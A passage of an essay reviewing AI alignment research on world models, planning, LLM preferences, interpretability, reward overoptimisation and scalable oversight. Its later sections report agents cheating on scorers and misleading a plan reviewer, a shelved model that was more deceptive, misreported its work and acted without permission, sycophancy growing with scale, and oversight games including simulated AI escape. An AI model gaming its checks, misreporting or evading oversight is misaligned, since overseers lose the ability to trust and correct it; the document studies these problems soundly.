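Allowing an error of 0.71 imposes no constraint, since an estimate of a 50% chance can't be off by more than 0.5. But even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must know its environment well if it does so on very long goals.

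The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the allowed error at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The model extracted from a generally competent agent could therefore omit the accident, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use that model to check whether a plan is safe.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

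The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, never acts at random, and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to those that randomise, though for the latter δ must be below one half. The extension also needs only simpler goals, each a choice between two alternatives. It still assumes that every state remains reachable, which excludes permanent mistakes, the kind that worry safety researchers most.

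This theorem is a better argument than the money pump for thinking that trained systems resemble the agents in the theory. Shah objected that even a twitching robot maximises some utility function. But a twitching robot would fail the competence test. The theorem is also about the real probabilities in the environment, not about beliefs that an observer could attribute to any behaviour.

But the theorem doesn't cover how an agent gets its goal, because a person supplies it. Richens and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. Someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may have no separate component that holds it. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the probabilities, however well it performs.

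### Planning

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

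Unlike MuZero, whose designers wrote its tree search, the Sokoban network has no built-in search or world model. It is a convolutional network with a memory, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such networks play better with extra time to compute, as a planner would, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square, a plan might record the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict these directions. The smallest probes had 160 parameters each and saw only the activity at one square, so they were unlikely to be computing the plan themselves. The probes did far better than similar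 ones that saw the board instead of the network's activity.

The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves before starting, the plans became more accurate during the wait.

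They also tested whether the plans control what the player does. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and altered the network's activity so that the plan avoided the short one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route and solved the puzzle in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they made random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the player push a box along a longer route. Altering the last layer worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. Altering the first layer was less effective, working 56.2% of the time compared with 31.5% for random changes. These results are much stronger evidence than the probes alone, since a probe can detect information that a network never uses.

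Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its memory channels store future moves, and the connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position. The network had learned part of a world model and was using it to extend its plans, which Richens and colleagues' theorem could not establish.

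So planning can arise without a designed planner, and people can find it, at least in Sokoban. The network's design helped the search, because Sokoban is played on a grid and convolution preserves that grid inside the network, which led Bush and colleagues to look for a plan stored square by square. A language model has no such grid to guide the search. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

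The learned planner also matches only part of agent theory. It resembles bidirectional search, a known algorithm, so existing theory helped the researchers recognise it. But every move in Sokoban has only one possible outcome, so a planner doesn't need to weigh probabilities or calculate expected utility. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples in which it abandoned a bad plan.

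### Preferences

Language models do many tasks, so their preferences are less obvious than those of a Sokoban network, which has only one. If the coherence arguments are right, more capable language models will choose more nearly as if they were maximising a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 models. They compiled 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented the options in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

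They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This description fitted models' choices better as the models became more capable. Random answers would produce a cycle like the one in the money pump in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models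 named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this resulted from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral option and one without.

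| | Mazeika and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 | 5 in the main surveys, GPT-4o for the question about lives |
| Permitted answers | A or B | Four-point scale, or five-point scale with a neutral option |
| Measure | Utilities fitted to many choices | Average ratings |
| Result on lives | About 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life | Unequal without the neutral option; neutral in 100% of comparisons with it |

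Both results could be correct. Someone with a very slight preference may say "no preference" when she can and still lean the same way whenever she has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues give a related explanation for models that always pick "A" whichever option comes first. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They conclude that always picking "A" expressed indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, so their method leaves some room for neutrality.

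The ten-to-one rate could still come from a slight preference for one nationality, rather than a strong one, if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. Saving ten Americans instead of one adds 0.1 × ln(10), or about 0.23, so ten American lives equal one Japanese life. But if the random variation in the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the model would favour Japan in only 59% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives.

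GPT-4o's neutral answers are not conclusive either. Developers train models to say that all lives have equal value, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny valuing some lives more than others when asked directly.

The two groups also disagree about whether models' answers stay the same when questions are presented differently. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers in a survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons before a rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. But Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and many changes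 of wording. The results may differ because the two groups asked about different things. An asteroid impact will rank below a gift of $500,000 in almost any format, so a list with such extremes can keep nearly the same order overall while many of the close decisions change. The close decisions matter most for alignment, because few people expect developers to have trouble training a model to make the obvious ones correctly.

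A model can also give coherent answers that don't guide its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

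| Change to the instructions | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Encouragement to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The margin of error on the 51.2% includes 50%, which would be an even result. An equally fictional harmful cause made the models' work worse, so they probably didn't ignore the sponsor just because it was obviously fictional. More likely, training had taught them to avoid helping harmful causes but had not connected their other rankings to the effort they put into writing.

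Preferences over the work itself may have more influence on what models do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they had chosen. More capable models also made more coherent choices. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect implies that, other things equal, a model would pick such a question only about one time in seven. This preference could make a model less honest without making it say anything false. But several models also favoured whichever option came in a particular position, so the researchers had to remove that effect statistically.

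Other recent results suggest that preferences depend on the setting in which researchers measure them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's decisions predict its later decisions substantially better than its stated preferences do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models' answers in standard preference tests with their behaviour in strategic games, and finds that the preferences do not directly carry over from the tests to the games. This dependence on setting is a more serious problem for a theorem about a single utility function than an occasional preference cycle, because a model could have coherent preferences within every setting that still differ between settings.

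### Can people read what networks learn?

Bush and colleagues knew what a Sokoban plan would look like before they searched for one. Discovering an unknown algorithm from a network's parameters is harder, and the best-known success involves modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that had learned this operation, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

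The networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The networks worked with 113 numbers instead of twelve. A network can't rotate anything directly, but it can multiply and add, and a rule from trigonometry does the rest:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

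For each possible answer c to the sum x + y, the network in effect calculates cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113) for several whole numbers k and adds up the results. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. Using several values of k makes the right answer easier to distinguish from its neighbours. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998 with k = 1, but only 0.014 with k = 28.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the computation and observing what failed. They also explained grokking, in which a network does well on its training examples long before it suddenly starts doing well on new ones. The improvement looks sudden, but the mechanism behind it develops gradually. The network memorises the examples, builds the trigonometric method alongside the memorised examples, and then discards what it memorised.

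Here a network learned an elegant method that nobody had built in. But modular addition has a short exact solution, so this does not show that networks find elegant solutions to messier problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, notes that the method is specific to modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers had also found that changing the training settings could make a network learn a different mechanism for the same task. If networks can learn different mechanisms even for modular addition, an explanation of one language model may not hold for another.

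Attempts to extend this work to language models had difficulties. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda then led, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to a recognisable concept. The team used the components to detect harmful requests, but ordinary linear probes did better, especially on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

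Two months later Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and one of Mazeika's co-authors, criticised the effort to explain networks mechanism by mechanism. He argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that a large model is probably too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could follow. This is close to Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. Hendrycks wanted researchers to study larger patterns in a network's activity instead, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they used linear probes to predict a model's utilities.

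Linear probes are also limited, because they need labelled examples. Bush and colleagues could label their data by playing each game to the end and seeing where the player went. DeepMind's team could label requests as harmful or harmless. Nobody has a set of examples labelled with a language model's true goals, so a probe for goals can learn only from what models say or do in situations that researchers already understand.

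In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They identified a set of internal representations that the company's model, Claude, can put into words, and named it the J-space after the Jacobian lens, the method they used to find it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

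This gives people a way to read part of a very large network without knowing in advance what they will find. But the J-space plays little part in most of what the model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts. An auditor who looks at the J-space might see a bad goal that operates through deliberate reasoning, but she might miss one that operates through habits, such as a learned tendency to avoid unwelcome questions.

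The finding is also new, and outside checks have only begun. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* at Anthropic's invitation, after several exchanges with one of its researchers while the report was still changing. Their questions influenced the final version and probably improved it, but the commentary is not a replication of the experiments.

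### What the off-switch theorem would need

The theory that guided Gurnee and colleagues came from neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache used experiments with people to help develop the idea that the brain has a global workspace, which makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. So far, the theory that has helped researchers understand a large language model is about real brains. This supports the medical comparison in Ngo's defence of theory more than it supports agent foundations.

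Agent theory describes trained systems most credibly where it can prove that any competent system must have a certain structure, as Richens and colleagues did for world models. Nobody has a comparable proof that competent systems must have goals that make them accept correction. None of these experiments tested whether a model defers to people because it is unsure what they want, as the robot in the off-switch game does.

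Mazeika and colleagues came closest by asking models to rank futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. More capable models ranked large reversals lower. A model that treated its preferences as uncertain guesses about what people want would probably be more open to such changes. But the researchers say their result does not show that current models resist correction, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is a good reason not to assume that a ranking predicts behaviour.

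Researchers could test the theorem more directly by giving a language model tasks in which it can act at once or ask a person first, and varying how clear the person's wishes are and how often the person makes mistakes. The theory predicts that the model will ask less often as it becomes more certain of what the person wants or as the person becomes less reliable. If the model's behaviour followed this pattern across many kinds of task, the theorem would describe something about the model. The theorem would not apply to a model that asked equally often however reliable the person was.

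## Does alignment improve with computation as performance does?

A developer could measure how often a language model asks before acting, then train it to score better. If Sutton is right, more compute should raise the score. Whether it also makes the model more aligned depends on how closely the score matches what people want, a problem that hardly arises in his examples. In chess the result of the game defines success, and a speech recogniser's error rate counts the words it gets wrong. Nobody has a score like that for alignment, so researchers use stand-ins such as raters' preferences, benchmark results, or another model's rating of a transcript.

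Bailey drew a similar distinction in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to Sutton and Brooks. In vision and speech, the metric and the goal coincide because people want systems that recognise objects and words. By contrast, in Bailey's account, researchers chose chess because they thought a machine could master it only by playing as humans do, but machines won without doing so. Bailey also mentions two Facebook bots that learned to negotiate over how to divide some items. Their designers wanted them to use coherent English and assumed that the task would require it, but the bots improved on the metric and abandoned the English.

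Sutton's history shows that search and learning can raise a score. That helps alignment only if the score still reflects the goal after heavy optimisation.

The analogy has a second gap, between performance, which is how well a system does on the cases people try, and assurance, which is justified confidence that it will behave acceptably in cases nobody has tried. AlphaZero lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish and was clearly the better player, but few people would trust an agent that deceived its operators in 6 of every 1,000 tasks. Testing is a slow way to get assurance. If a system passes N independent tests in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is under one in a million would take about three million passing tests, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

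### How far can developers optimise a stand-in?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as developers optimise harder for a proxy for it. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

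One of their two methods was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which says how far the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. They defined d as its square root, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4 and choosing from 60,000 gives 3.2. The gold reward R, measured from the original model's average, followed

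R = d(α − βd)

α is the initial rate at which the reward rises, and β determines how soon the stand-in becomes misleading. The values in the table are invented, with α = 1 throughout.

| d | Gold reward if β = 0.1 | Gold reward if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

With β = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the original model's, and beyond that they are worse. In general, the reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, but reinforcement learning, the other method tested, can move a model much further from where it started. Its curve has a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

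This is worse than the levelling-off that Sutton describes. Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold reward comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on favouring length well past the point where extra length helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, with both normally distributed, each extra point of predicted reward would bring half a point of gold reward on average, and the gold reward would never fall.

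β fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. As the table shows, halving β moves the peak twice as far out and makes it twice as high, but does not remove it. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. On this evidence, which covers only two language model sizes, using more compute for the reward model reduces over-optimisation, but using it for the language model makes little difference.

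A method like this improves with compute, as Hoogland wants safety methods to, but developers have to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could watch the gold reward fall, but a developer who relies on human ratings usually sees only the stand-in. A theory that predicts the peak would therefore be useful, and Gao and colleagues' formula is a modest example. They chose it using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

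Their experiment leaves out errors by the human judges, such as those in an earlier study they mention, where a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that the curves may break down once models are capable enough to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

Removing the reward model does not solve the problem of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

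More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the feedback and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The reason for the log M is fairly simple. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help anyone do better than pick the best of 2M, however much compute goes into studying them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises this ceiling by only about 41%.

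The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. A reward model that had learned general principles could in theory do better. But when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger model, the results closely followed a curve of the predicted shape. Sutton complained that the supply of human text does not grow with compute, and neither does the supply of human judgement. Developers can replace human judges with AI, but then any consistent error in the AI's judgements becomes part of the training target.

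### Which kinds of safety come with scale?

Some measures of safety improve as models grow. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on standard measures of ability and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. In the table, 100% would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less safe.

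| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
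| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the safety benchmarks in the first three rows mostly measure ability. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and each of these three benchmarks correlated more strongly than that with the combined score. An optimist could take the results as good news, since a laboratory that only buys more compute will get models that know more about ethics and repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing."

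I would expect both interpretations to be partly right — a model has to know what people consider wrong in order to avoid it.

But the same knowledge would also help a model conceal wrongdoing, and the last two rows concern what models do with what they know. Sycophancy grew with capability. The growth was almost as strong in base models, which have not yet been trained on human preferences, so such training can't fully explain it. The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker because scores differed little between models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later training may have changed the pattern.

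Training data can change such tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of the kind Dearnaley's plan calls for. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. Some models also saw artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

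| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after later training. When every model had gone through the same further stages and received a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit.

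This favours Dearnaley's approach, since nobody needed a theory of goals to get the result. But choosing between two written actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Zhou and Ackerman's competition also showed that a model's choices between outcomes may have little influence on its work. Tice and colleagues tested only one model size, so their experiment can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with compute.

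### Automated search for alignment methods

The most direct application of Sutton's advice is to search for alignment methods automatically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes such a search, run at Anthropic with agents based on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

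The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. This matters because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

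For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

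Human knowledge still mattered, as Brooks would expect. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach, and removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution used only 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and Gao and colleagues' work gives good reason to expect the score to overstate the real improvement. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

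Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results are strong evidence that search can fix failures that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. An agent can't search for a fix to a failure that has no benchmark. The team also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

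*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why assurance is harder to automate. In much alignment research, a person's approval of a result does not show that it is correct, so agents trained to win approval may produce systematic errors that nobody notices. Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety if people misjudge how the uncertainties in those results are related. For example, several safety studies that depend on one doubtful assumption can all miss the same flaw, and more studies of the same kind would not help. Dearnaley's plan to have models check one another has the same weakness, since the models may share mistakes.

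Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such work. Developers can train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, which requires a way to predict how training generalises. That requires theory, though more a theory of learning than a theory of ideal agents. Alternatively, developers can help people judge difficult work better, for example by dividing it into parts that they can check.

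### Can oversight keep up?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using four games in which one model tries to evade another's oversight. They gave each model a general Elo rating and measured how success in each role changed with the rating. They then fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer.

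| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where villagers must find a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Inspecting code for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time. The estimated success rates generally fell further against still stronger systems.

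Oversight can therefore improve with compute and still fall behind if the system it supervises improves faster. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In code inspection, greater capability mainly helped the side hiding something. Researchers can use such measurements to choose between oversight methods before relying on them. However, these games are much simpler than real supervision, and the models were only playing roles assigned in their instructions.

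Ability and alignment have also moved in opposite directions in a commercial model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

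These changes may be connected, since training an agent to push through obstacles can also teach it to push through limits that people set on purpose. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. One model can't establish a trend, and OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Still, the case is a counterexample to the idea that alignment automatically improves with ability. It also shows that ordinary testing can catch a problem before release, without any general theory of agents.

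Tests are less useful when the system being tested tries to learn how they work. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on a security incident during one of OpenAI's evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that agents spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents apparently did this to understand how the scorer worked.

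Gao and colleagues had left this possibility out of their experiments because their models were too weak for it. A larger reward model or a longer list of benchmarks may not help much against an agent that studies how it is scored. Developers can hide the scorer and keep some tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did, or use interpretability to look for evidence that does not depend on the agent's answers. But even three million clean tests would not show that an agent is safe if it can recognise a test, because the calculation assumes it behaves the same way outside tests.
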